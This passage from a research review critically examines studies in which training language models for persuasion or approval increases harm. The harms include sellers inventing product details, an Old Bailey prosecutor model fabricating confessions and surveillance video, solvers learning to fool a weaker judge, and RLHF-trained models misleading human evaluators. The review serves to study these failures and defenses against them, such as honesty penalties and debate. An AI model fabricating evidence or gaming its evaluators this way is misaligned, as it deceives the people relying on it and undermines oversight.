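The three posts suggest that errors could multiply even if no reader prefers them. Readers choosing between two posts may prefer the one with concrete figures, and these simulated readers could not check the figures against the article. A model that learns to include more figures will get more of them wrong, even if its error rate per figure stays the same. The invented silicone also fits this explanation, because it makes a vague pitch specific. Testing the explanation would require knowing how many posts contained any figure, but the study counts only those with an unsupported one. If this explanation is right, the audience is rewarding detail,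 and a developer could keep that reward and add a check on the details.

### Adding the audience's reasons

Text feedback won slightly more often than rejection fine-tuning. Its average gain over the baseline was larger in elections (4.0 points against 3.3) and on social media (5.0 against 4.1), and about the same in sales (3.2 for both). When the two trained versions of a model competed directly, text feedback won four of the six contests, by at most 3.6 points.

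The harms rose by similar amounts, with an average increase across the ten rows of the table of 0.95 percentage points after rejection fine-tuning and 1.02 after text feedback. But Qwen produced more social media disinformation after text feedback than after rejection fine-tuning, while Llama produced less. The paper calls the increases similar on average in one passage and steeper for text feedback in another, and the first description fits the numbers better.

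Text feedback changes the training data as well as the objective, because it adds training text written entirely by GPT-4o mini, the model that later chooses the winners. El and Zou acknowledge that text feedback may be teaching the model stylistic cues that a simulated audience favours because they match its own style. If so, text feedback should help less when the writer already shares the audience's style, and one of their side experiments is consistent with this. When GPT-4o mini was also the writer and the audience had biographies, text feedback did worse than rejection fine-tuning by 1.9 points in sales and 2.4 on social media. The side experiment reports no harm rates, and it has no election results because OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected that job as election-related.

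### Which gain goes with which harm

In the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales accompanies a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different training runs. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales rose by 6.3 points and its misrepresentation rate rose by 5.7%, or about one extra pitch in 1,024. The 14.0% rise came after text feedback.

The election figures combine results from different models and training methods. The 4.9-point gain in vote share comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populism come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which raised its vote share by only 2.4 points. In the Llama run, disinformation rose 26.2% and populism 8.5%, so the combined figures understate the disinformation that accompanied the 4.9-point gain and overstate the populism. The social media figures all come from Qwen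 trained with text feedback.

The 6.3% figure for "sales" means that GPT-4o mini chose the trained model's pitch over the baseline's 56.3% of the time. It is not a forecast that a shop would sell 6.3% more.

El and Zou's abstract on the website of ICML, a major machine learning conference, still contains the mismatched pairs, and IBM Think, IBM's technology news site, repeated them in an article about the study. The article also described the training as an iterative feedback loop, although it had only one round.

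In the sales runs, larger gains did not come with more harm. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% in a run that gained practically nothing, while Llama's rose by 6% in the run that gained most. This doesn't fit the idea of a bargain, which implies that success requires harm and that harm should therefore increase with the gains.

El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases. But each case can contain only three points: the baseline, which is zero on both scales by definition, and the two trained versions. If both trained versions are somewhat above zero on both scales, a positive correlation is close to guaranteed. A later version of the figure illustrates the claim, but readers cannot use it to test the claim because, as its caption says, it shows only the cases in which gains and harms both rose under both methods.

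### Nine pitches and fifteen pitches

The 57% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation is an increase from about 9 of 1,024 pitches flagged by GPT-4o before training to about 15 after. Counts of rare events vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation close to the square root of the expected count. If training had changed nothing and both versions wrote such pitches at a rate of 12 per 1,024, the standard deviation would be about 3.5 for each count and about √(12 + 12), or 4.9, for the gap between them. A gap of six or more would then appear roughly one time in four.

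The evidence is stronger for Qwen's social media disinformation, where the count rose from about 17 posts to 49 after text feedback. If both versions had the same true rate, about 33 per 1,024, the gap between their counts would have a standard deviation of about 8. The observed gap of 32 is four times that, and chance would produce it less than once in a thousand tries. Comparing the percentages, 57% and 189%, does not show how much stronger this evidence is. The 14.0% rise in the abstract is a change from about 23 pitches to 27.

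By the same check, three of the twenty changes in the table are significant at the usual 5% level. Two are Qwen's rises in social media disinformation, and the third is Llama's fall after text feedback, which is only just significant. The check treats the texts as separate samples, and a test that compared texts about the same product might detect smaller changes. It also ignores that most of the changes are in the same direction. This pattern is some evidence, but weaker than eighteen independent results would be, because both methods share a baseline and some of the judges read the same texts.

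A judge's mistakes also matter more when the behaviour is rare. If GPT-4o wrongly flags one honest pitch in 200, about five of the baseline's nine flags are false alarms, and the true number of dishonest pitches more than doubles, from about four to ten. But if livelier prose causes more false alarms, training could have changed the pitches' style without changing their honesty.

The wording of the misrepresentation judge's prompt adds to the doubt. Its criterion, based on American consumer protection law, is whether a pitch recommends, instructs, justifies or minimises unfair competition or deceptive practices. A pitch that invents a silicone case is deceptive, but it does not recommend deception to anyone, so it would pass under a literal reading. GPT-4o seems to have applied the criterion more loosely, since human annotators agreed with its label on 18 of 20 pitches.

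### A second audience

El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with an audience based on short demographic profiles instead of biographies. They drew each attribute at random, producing profiles such as a 27-year-old urban man with little education and a low income. The trained models again beat their baselines, usually by more than with the biographies. The harms were less consistent, as the average relative changes show.

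| Harm | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism (elections) | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation (elections) | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation (social media) | +71.1% | +9.2% |

(The paper's main table gives lower averages for the first audience, such as 19.4% for misrepresentation, because it averages in the baselines' own zeros.)

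In the revised paper, El and Zou reply that the phenomenon replicates but its strength depends on the harm and the audience. They suggest that populism and exaggerated marketing may appeal to almost everyone, while disinformation and unsafe encouragement may work by appealing to features such as a person's worldview or life history, which the biographies contain and the profiles lack. That could be right, but the repeat experiment also suggests noise as a simpler explanation.

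The baseline models were not trained on either audience, and their writing instructions do not mention one, so their rates should differ between the two experiments only by chance. GPT-4o flagged 7.8% of Llama's baseline posts for disinformation in the first experiment and 5.9% in the second, a fall of a quarter. Qwen's baseline rate rose from 1.7% to 2.7%, an increase of 63%. Differences of this size are about what the square-root calculation predicts for a thousand posts. They are far larger than the published error bars, which cover noise in the judging but not differences between samples or training runs. For Llama's baseline in the first experiment, the judging noise was 2.6% of the rate.

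The paper bases its claim that the overall shift is significant on those error bars. It divides each change by the variation between judge runs and averages the results. For election disinformation with the second audience, the average change is exactly zero, but this method puts it 2.36 standard deviations from zero. Most of that gap comes from one model whose three judge runs happened to agree almost perfectly.

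Having two baselines makes it easier to see which findings hold up:

- **Populism** rose in all eight runs. Llama's baselines scored 23.0% and 20.9%, and its four trained versions all scored between 23.9% and 25.0%. Pooled, the difference is one that chance would produce about three times in a hundred.
- **Misrepresentation** also rose in all eight runs, but by so little that pooling them gives an increase from about 17 flagged pitches per 1,024 to about 21, which is still within the range of chance. Qwen did gain sales with the second audience, by up to 7.8 points, and there its misrepresentation hardly moved (from 12 pitches to 13).
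- **Qwen's social media disinformation** reached 4.8% after text feedback with both audiences, well above either baseline. After rejection fine-tuning it was 4.0% with one audience and 2.4% with the other. The 4.0% had seemed to exceed the most that one round of selection between two texts can do, which is to double the starting rate. The average of the two baselines is 2.2%, and against that figure the excess disappears.

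The best-supported effect of rewarding votes is a change of style, and it is debatable whether that change is harmful. The best-supported increase in unsupported claims appeared in one of the two models. Llama's posts show no sign of a similar increase with either audience.

El and Zou also stress that the harms emerged even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. Every condition, including the baselines, had these instructions, so the study cannot show how much they restrained the baseline or fine-tuned models. El told IBM Think that optimisation may push behaviour out of bounds if developers do not build in constraints, and described the study as "a cautionary tale". That warning is reasonable and does not depend on the percentages in the abstract.

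### Whether people make the same choices

In the revised paper, El and Zou report a test on forty people recruited online. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one from a baseline and one from the trained model, and chose which would make them more likely to buy. The test covered 49 products, split between two groups of twenty participants. After excluding two participants who failed attention checks and a few skipped questions, 925 choices remained, of which 520 (56.2%) favoured the trained model. The simulated audience had favoured the same model, Llama trained with text feedback, 55.9% of the time.

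The match is close but may be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.00016 treats the 925 choices as independent, but they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs. If one description in a pair is better written, most people will choose it, so nineteen choices about the same pair provide much less information than nineteen choices about different products. If choices about the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, the result would not reach the usual threshold for significance.

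The test also measures only the gain. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of this model's pitches, so a set of 49 would contain one or two flagged pitches, too few to show whether false claims helped persuade people. The participants did not see the original listing, and they spent no money. El and Zou think real users might mitigate the problem by drawing on outside knowledge and penalising fabrications.

They also respond to the objection that simulated shoppers are not people by arguing that if AI assistants come to do the shopping, a pitch will have to persuade a language model, so a simulated audience will resemble the real one. But a shopping assistant could probably open the product listing, which these simulated shoppers could not do, and a language model can easily check a pitch against a listing. Repeating the experiment with an audience that sees the listing would take little computing time, since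 all the reported runs together took about 75 hours on single processors.

### Other algorithms and other markets

El and Zou didn't test DPO or GRPO, so their results don't show whether either would do more harm with the same audience. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) provides some evidence on the role of the algorithm. It trained buyers to bargain with sellers under incomplete information, using either GRPO or CISPO, a related reinforcement learning algorithm. On identical scenarios, the two kinds of trained buyer paid essentially the same prices and were about equally honest (the difference of 0.013 could easily be chance). However, the CISPO buyers closed deals more often, by 6.3 percentage points.

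This result supports the view that the reward matters more than the choice between similar algorithms. However, in the CISPO experiments, the sellers' honesty fell by 0.10 and 0.12 in two of four control comparisons, though it should not have changed because the sellers were not trained. The study therefore treats its GRPO findings on deception as more reliable. GRPO and CISPO are also much more similar to each other than either is to rejection fine-tuning.

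Preference optimisation can also reduce the use of propaganda techniques. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) found that language models asked to write propaganda used name-calling, loaded language, appeals to fear, flag-waving and exaggeration, and that fine-tuning significantly reduced their use of these techniques. The most effective method was ORPO, a relative of DPO. The effect of such a method depends on who or what labels one text as better, because the method itself does not favour or penalise emotive language. Labels from an audience that enjoys loaded language could train a model to use more of it.

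Much of the uncertainty in the sales and social media experiments comes from deciding which claims are false. Wei and colleagues avoided a lot of it by giving their prosecutor model a fixed list of evidence, so a judge could check every claim against the list.

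## Reinforcement learning where every claim can be checked

Wei and colleagues built their experiment on 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each comes with a summary of the charge and a numbered list of evidence, such as a witness's testimony or what a constable found. A language model playing the prosecutor sees the list and argues for conviction over three rounds. The judge counts a fabrication if a speech asserts the existence of a witness, document, object, date or number that appears in neither the list nor the summary.

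The prosecutors were two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A larger Qwen model played the juror, which could not see the evidence list and reported a probability of guilt after each speech. A neutral juror started at 50%, and a stubborn juror started at 10% with instructions to discount rhetoric and require overwhelming, corroborated proof. The prompt told the prosecutor to make conviction as likely as possible and to be honest about what it presented, but the reward depended on the juror's probability, not on honesty.

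According to the juror's instructions, the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence, but whatever the prosecutor reveals "is always true". A juror who accepts this has no reason to doubt an invented confession and is right to raise its estimate of guilt. Real jurors get no such assurance, so all the results should be read as showing what a model learns to say to an audience that trusts it completely. Fabrication would probably work less well on an audience that expected it.

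### From one fabrication per game to six

Before training against the stubborn juror, the 4-billion-parameter model raised the juror's probability of guilt by an average of 0.49, and the 8-billion-parameter model raised it by 0.37. After 100 steps of GRPO, both raised it by an average of 0.86. The largest possible rise was 0.9, so both trained models left the juror almost certain of guilt. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. After training, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of games against the neutral juror.

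In one transcript, the stubborn juror's objections prompted the trained 4-billion-parameter model to fabricate evidence. Charles Henley, a sailor, had accused George Ackerman and David Gutteridge of stealing his bag of clothes. In the first round, the model argued mainly from the list. A constable had found the clothes under a bed in Gutteridge's locked room, and both men had denied seeing the bag. The juror moved from 10% to 45% and wrote that it still lacked an eyewitness or a confession. In the second round, the model invented a handwritten note in which Gutteridge admitted putting the clothes under the bed. It also invented surveillance video from a public house, although the trial was held no later than 1913, before such video existed. The juror's reply had indicated which fabrications would help most, and a model that writes a single sales pitch gets no such guidance.

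Wei and colleagues also had the judge look for 42 persuasion tactics, 31 of which they class as aligned and 11 as misaligned. Four of the misaligned tactics distort facts: false information (their name for fabrication), misrepresentation of real evidence, false promises and rumours. The other seven are coercive and include threats, impersonating an authority, misstating the burden of proof and "belief coercion", which means dictating the juror's conclusion. The average number of misaligned tactics per game rose by more than 25%. This increase is much smaller than the one in fabrications because each tactic counts only once per game, so a game with six invented exhibits scores the same as a game with one.

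The list of aligned tactics includes time pressure and appeals to guilt, fear and anger, so this study's judge passes some speeches that Akbulut and colleagues' judge would flag. The 25% figure would not reflect a shift towards more emotive speeches, so the study is evidence only about deception and coercion.

After the courtroom training, both models also fabricated substantially more in two games they had not trained on, and the 8-billion-parameter model's count more than doubled. Wei and colleagues took the games from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house with five known features, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient using five known facts. The house result is stronger evidence because that game had 211 versions, while the nutrition game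 had only 28, all made from the same five facts.

Doctoral students reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them (0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance). They saw the verdicts before giving their own opinion, which tends to raise agreement. The 30 games came from the starting models and from models that Wei and colleagues had trained with a penalty for misaligned tactics, and none came from the models behind the headline result. Still, the judge was cautiously instructed to put doubtful claims, inferences and loaded descriptions in a separate category, and the published transcripts contain obvious inventions. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, so luck in a single training run is an unlikely explanation.

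### Which tactics moved the juror

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to see which tactics the reward favoured. Both models argued each of the 100 test cases under 44 prompts: the ordinary one, one that listed every tactic but forbade the misaligned ones, and one for each of the 42 tactics that told the model to use only that tactic. They then removed the average differences between cases and between combinations of prompt and model, so that an easy case could not create a correlation by itself.

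Training most increased misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information, which were also among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final belief. But logical appeal and anchoring (giving the listener an early reference point) had positive associations too, so the models could also have earned a higher reward honestly. Wei and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever rewarding behaviour is easiest to find. This explanation fits small models, for which inventing a confession is probably easier than assembling a good circumstantial case.

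These are correlations, and the prosecutor may choose its tactics based on how the trial is going, since it sees the juror's latest probability before each speech. If it declares guilt to be "over 90%" mainly when the juror is already close to convinced, the phrase will be associated with high final beliefs even if it has no effect. The prosecutor may also invent evidence when the juror's probability isn't rising, which would make fabrication look less effective than it is.

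### Whether the model recognises its own fabrications

Wei and colleagues consider whether the fabrications are deception, where the model can recognise that a claim is unsupported but makes it anyway, or hallucination, where it fails to recognise this. To distinguish the two, they saved each model before training, after 50 steps and after 100 steps, and collected 100 fabricated claims from each saved version. They then asked every version, in two ways, whether each claim was a true fact about the case. The *direct* question gave only the charge and the evidence as context. The *in-role* question replayed the trial up to the speech that contained the claim, where the judge interrupted and required a truthful answer for the court record.

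Claims the model made later in training were easier to recognise as fabricated, as one would expect if the fabrications had become more blatant. But when versions of the model from different points in training judged the same claims, the later versions accepted more of them as true. The model also made errors at a higher rate in role than when questioned directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are not deliberate, because the model no longer recognises them as fabrications.

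The test supports this conclusion only weakly. A model that answers "true" in the role of prosecutor may be continuing to lie, so the extra errors in that role could be deception. The test also contained only fabricated claims. If training made a model more likely to answer "true" to anything that helps the prosecution, its error rate would rise even if it could tell real evidence from invented evidence as well as before. Mixing in real items from the list would have revealed this.

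The paper illustrates the test with a doubtful example from the trial of Francis Smith for killing Thomas Millwood in 1804, during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The supposedly fabricated claim is that nobody reported seeing a phantom that night. But the rules for judging fabrication exclude statements about missing evidence, and if the list records no sighting, a model could reasonably call the claim true.

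Another transcript makes confusion look more plausible, because the model's fabrication contains errors that a competent liar would have avoided. The model was prosecuting Samuel Harvey for an assault on 3 November 1849, under instructions that forbade every misaligned tactic. Its written reasoning included "No false claims or misrepresentation", but its speech then quoted an invented letter. The letter was dated 1 November, two days before the assault, but the speech placed it a week before. The letter contained a warning addressed to Harvey, which the speech presented as a threat Harvey had made.

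Wei and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by training the models to detect fabrications. They kept the belief reward and also trained the models to label claims as true or false, using real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one detail changed, and the models' own fabrications. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, yet they used about as many misaligned tactics per game as models without the extra training. If most fabrications had been honest mistakes, better recognition should have prevented many of them. However, the comparison counts tactics, so it could miss a fall from six fabrications per game to three. A model that answers correctly when asked also may not check its claims while writing.

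### Keeping the algorithm and changing the reward

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to make the prosecutor more honest. Comparing them helps to separate the effect of the reward from that of reinforcement learning. The simplest was a guidance prompt that defined all 42 tactics and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. They also used supervised fine-tuning on 614 "clean" games, in which the judge had found no misaligned tactic. One set came from the model itself and another from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Finally, they ran GRPO with a reward that subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned tactic in a game.

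| Intervention, with the guidance prompt throughout | Fall in misaligned tactics per game, 4-billion model | Fall, 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| SFT on the model's own clean games | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| SFT on GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| 200 steps of GRPO with the penalty | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| SFT on GPT-5.4-mini's clean games, then 200 steps of GRPO with the penalty | 72.1% | 60.5% |

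Fine-tuning a model on its own clean games is a form of rejection fine-tuning, like El and Zou's training on shoppers' choices. Here the selector removed games with misaligned tactics, and the fine-tuned model used fewer of those tactics.

After the fine-tuning, Wei and colleagues trained the models with 100 steps of GRPO that rewarded only belief shift, and the models quickly went back to misaligned tactics. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's games remained somewhat more aligned than the others after the same number of steps, so good examples delayed or reduced the damage.

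Adding the penalty cut misaligned tactics by more than half, with the same model, juror and algorithm. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning as such, caused the harm. Wei and colleagues used that reward only with GRPO, so the study cannot show whether DPO or rejection fine-tuning would have produced as much fabrication if trained on the same juror's beliefs.

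The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion, perhaps partly because it doesn't grow with repeated fabrications. The first invented witness lowers the reward by 0.3, which offsets a 30-point rise in the juror's belief, but a second and a third lower it no further. Penalizing each fabricated claim would fix this. The model may also have learned to hide tactics from the judge, since the same judge supplied the penalty and counted the tactics afterwards. The students' review offers some reassurance, because two of the four models it covered had trained with the penalty, but they had trained for 100 steps, and the results in the table come from 200.

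Honesty made the prosecutors somewhat less persuasive. Training on belief alone, from the ordinary prompt, raised the average belief shift by 76% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 132% for the 8-billion-parameter model. With the penalty and no clean games, the increases were 27.3% and 26.0%. When training started from GPT-5.4-mini's games, they were 31.0% and 48.5%. Part of the gap comes from lying to a juror who believes everything, so an honest prosecutor could not close it entirely.

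In individual cases, the loss of persuasiveness could be small. After training on clean games and then with the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model prosecuted Ackerman and Gutteridge again. It argued from the clothes under the bed, the locked room, the false denials and Gutteridge's remark when arrested that nobody should make a fuss, and it introduced no note or video. The stubborn juror went from 10% to 35% after the first speech and to 82% after the second, when it voted to convict.

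### Whether the same speeches would move people

The speeches that Wei and colleagues class as belief coercion sound strange. In one, the prosecutor says "I urge you to update your belief", and in another, the prosecutor tells the juror that the probability of guilt is now 98% or higher. Real prosecutors also urge juries to convict, so some of this is ordinary advocacy in unusual vocabulary. That vocabulary comes from the experiment, where the instructions to both players describe beliefs that update by Bayes' rule. The juror must answer with a single number between 0 and 1 before giving any explanation, so a speech that contains a number gives it something to copy. People do not reach verdicts this way, and there is little reason to think that "update your belief" would move them.

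Invented evidence is more likely to work on people. A genuine signed confession is powerful evidence, so a human juror who believed the note was real would have good reason to convict. It is unclear how often people would believe it, especially if a defence lawyer could ask to see it.

Models that play audiences also judge arguments differently from people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind with whether real people had changed theirs, and found only slight agreement for every model tested. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. Training on such an audience should encourage invented experts and official documents, while training on people might encourage more emotive writing. An experiment with simulated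 jurors could therefore overstate the risk of fabrication and understate the risk of emotive persuasion.

A different simulated juror might also have been harder to fool. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns models as legal decision-makers, cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. Wei and colleagues told their juror not to reason out loud. But when they repeated their comparison of interventions with another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the juror, the trade-offs between persuasion and misaligned tactics looked similar.

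In other training experiments, too, the persuasive gains were not specific to one listener. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a single Llama listener, with PPO (an older reinforcement learning algorithm) and with GRPO. The trained model was also more persuasive with listeners from two other families, Mistral and Qwen. The gains therefore don't come from a trick that works on only one model, but all these listeners are language models and may share the same weaknesses.

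Language models share a tendency to give up correct answers under pressure. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions fell from 55.9% to 27.3% after three rounds of misleading persuasion. The title of a 2026 paper by Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues, *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, connects this weakness with trained persuaders. Training a model to persuade listeners with this weakness can reward it for misleading them.

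Simulated listeners can also provide a kind of reward that people cannot. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a persuader on signals read from the listener's internal state during the conversation, instead of waiting for the final outcome. This more frequent feedback made the persuader substantially more persuasive than training on outcomes alone did, including with unfamiliar listeners.

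### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model less deceptive. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, compares what the listener believes with the truth. In the house game, a judge estimates the buyer's belief about each of the five features before and after the conversation. The score is the increase in the total distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth, divided by the number of the seller's turns. This captures misleading hints and omissions that a count of false statements would miss. On 60 dialogues rated by 20 people, the score correlated with human ratings of deceptiveness at 0.79, higher than the four other measures in the study.

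This measure can improve even when the seller lies, because true statements can offset false ones. Suppose a buyer starts out 50% confident that the house has each of the five features, a total distance of 2.5 from the truth. The house has only three of them, but the seller claims it has all five, and the buyer believes everything. The distance falls to 2, so the score improves despite two lies. A seller trained on this measure could learn to offset a profitable lie with harmless facts.

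The study fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters in several ways and tested each version on the house game. In the table below, KTO is a method related to DPO that learns from single outputs labeled good or bad, and REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| SFT | 0.52 | 0.37 |
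| SFT on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarding task success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, penalising deception | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| REINFORCE, penalising deception | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, penalising deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The abstract reports a 77.6% reduction in deception, which compares the PPO version's 0.11 with the 0.49 of Llama's released chat version. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a different model, and the reduction from that model's own baseline is still 74%. The paper also reports that task performance did not suffer significantly, but the task reward fell by almost a quarter, from 0.52 to 0.40. SFT on filtered dialogues reduced deception less, but without any such loss.

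Unlike Wei and colleagues' study, these rows allow comparisons across rewards and across algorithms. With KTO, misalignment was 0.44 when the reward was task success and 0.28 when it was honesty. With the honesty reward, misalignment across three algorithms ranged from 0.28 with KTO to 0.11 with PPO. The choice of algorithm therefore affected how much the behaviour changed, although some of that spread may come from how strongly each run optimised for the reward, which the study behind these rows did not equalise.

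The KTO run on task success is weak evidence that rewarding sales is harmless. Deception barely changed, but the seller's task reward went down, so the run didn't test what a seller learns when training makes it more successful. The table has no PPO run that rewards sales alone, which would have been the natural counterpart to the courtroom experiment.

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared pretrained Llama models with their released chat versions, without further training. In the house game, the chat versions misled the buyer more (0.49 against 0.37 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 0.67 against 0.20 for the 70-billion-parameter model). In the nutrition game, they misled the patient less (0.13 against 0.44 for the smaller model, and 0.33 against 0.52 for the larger). Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the differences to RLHF, but released chat models go through several kinds of fine-tuning,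 and a pretrained model may converse too poorly to mislead anyone systematically. The reversal between the games is still informative, because misleading a buyer helps to get a viewing, whereas a nutritionist can succeed with the facts.

### Adding an opponent

Wei and colleagues' prosecutor never faces a defence lawyer. Research on debate has studied what difference an opponent makes, because some researchers hope to use debates between models to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained one model to win debates and another, a "consultant", to persuade a judge with no opponent.

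The task was to answer multiple-choice questions about short stories. The speakers could read the story, but the judge saw only their speeches and the passages they quoted. Each speaker argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The speakers were copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained first on transcripts of earlier debates and then with a variant of DPO that used the judge's confidence to set how strongly to prefer one speech over another. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts because the original agreed 72% of the time with a speaker who had no opponent.

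Both models became more persuasive. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge sided with the consultant 50% of the time, up from 36%. Training the debater also made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, although the training did not reward accuracy. Training the consultant, which argued without an opponent, did not detectably raise or lower the judge's accuracy.

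After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though the consultant's drop was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quotations were repeated from its first. Success with the training judge also predicted success with an unfamiliar judge, GPT-4o, much better for debaters (a correlation of 0.98) than for consultants (0.51). The consultant seems to have learned what worked on the training judge. Apart from a few training settings, the algorithm and type of reward were nearly the same in both cases, so the most likely cause of the difference is that the debater had an opponent.

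Most of the benefit of debate came from showing the judge the best case for each answer, and rebuttal does not seem to have helped. Debates with a single round of speeches, where neither debater could respond to the other, gave verdicts as accurate as debates with rebuttal. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge two consultants arguing for opposite answers side by side, accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for debates and 68% for one consultant.

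Some earlier results were worse for lone advocates. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Arnesen and colleagues note that the judge in one such study agreed with its strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, a weakness they had trained out of their own judge. *Confirmation bias* also cites criticism of using consultants as a point of comparison. In its own experiments, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how an ordinary assistant works, though prosecutors and salespeople do have an assigned side.

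The gains from debate also depend on the task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate tends to help when it reveals passages the judge cannot otherwise see, and that its advantage over a lone consultant has been smaller in mathematics, coding and logic.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the judge's verdicts can be checked against an answer key. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged them without the key. When the solver trained alone, the judge's approval kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions peaked and then fell, because the solver had learned to write incorrect solutions that convinced the judge. With a critic that earned reward when the judge rejected a solution, accuracy peaked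 at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak.

However, in preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long text. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think that without some such restriction, debate training probably teaches models to exploit the judge by default. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

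An opponent in the Old Bailey game could tell the juror that Gutteridge's note is not on the evidence list. But a defence lawyer who earns reward only for acquittals has as much reason to invent an alibi as the prosecutor has to invent a confession, and a juror who believes both has no way to choose between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports in its title that debate helps people but not weaker models, so a simulated juror may be a poor guide to how much an opponent would protect a human one.

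## Training on human approval and user feedback

Developers train most assistants to give answers that people rate highly, rather than to argue for an assigned side as prosecutors and salespeople do. A rating does not measure whether an answer sold something or changed someone's belief.

Suppose a customer asks whether a phone case allows wireless charging, and it doesn't. Training that rewards only sales gives a model no reward for admitting this, but training that rewards approval may, since the customer might give a thumbs-up to a model that admits it and suggests another case. But if the customer remarks that phone cases are a waste of money, training on approval encourages the model to agree, while training on sales encourages it to argue.

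A persuasion reward can be written as s × (belief after − belief before), where s is +1 or −1 depending on the assigned side. Switching sides flips the sign of the reward for every text. An approval reward has no s, so any direction it favours depends on the reader. This difference matters most for partisan content, where training on votes for one candidate pushes every speech the same way, whereas training on users' approval pushes each reply towards the views of the user who asked. If half the users lean left and half lean right, replies could become more partisan for everyone while the model's average political lean stays at zero.

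When a model's answer is a claim that the reader must accept or reject, rewarding approval also rewards persuasion. People approve of an argument largely because it convinces them, so their approval rewards the model for being persuasive about whichever answer it chose.

### Wrong answers that people accepted more often

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this overlap on people. They used two open models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which are now several generations old. The Llama model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The DeepSeek model wrote short programs. Answers to both tasks could be checked reliably, because several readers without a time limit had settled the right answer to each question, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

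The baselines were models trained on example arguments and programs by supervised fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues then trained them with PPO on three rewards. For the questions, one reward model predicted people's verdicts on such answers and arguments, and another predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitates people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The substitute correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

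People then judged the results without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Participants were paid more for correct judgments.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
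|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. With the task-specific reward model, people did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

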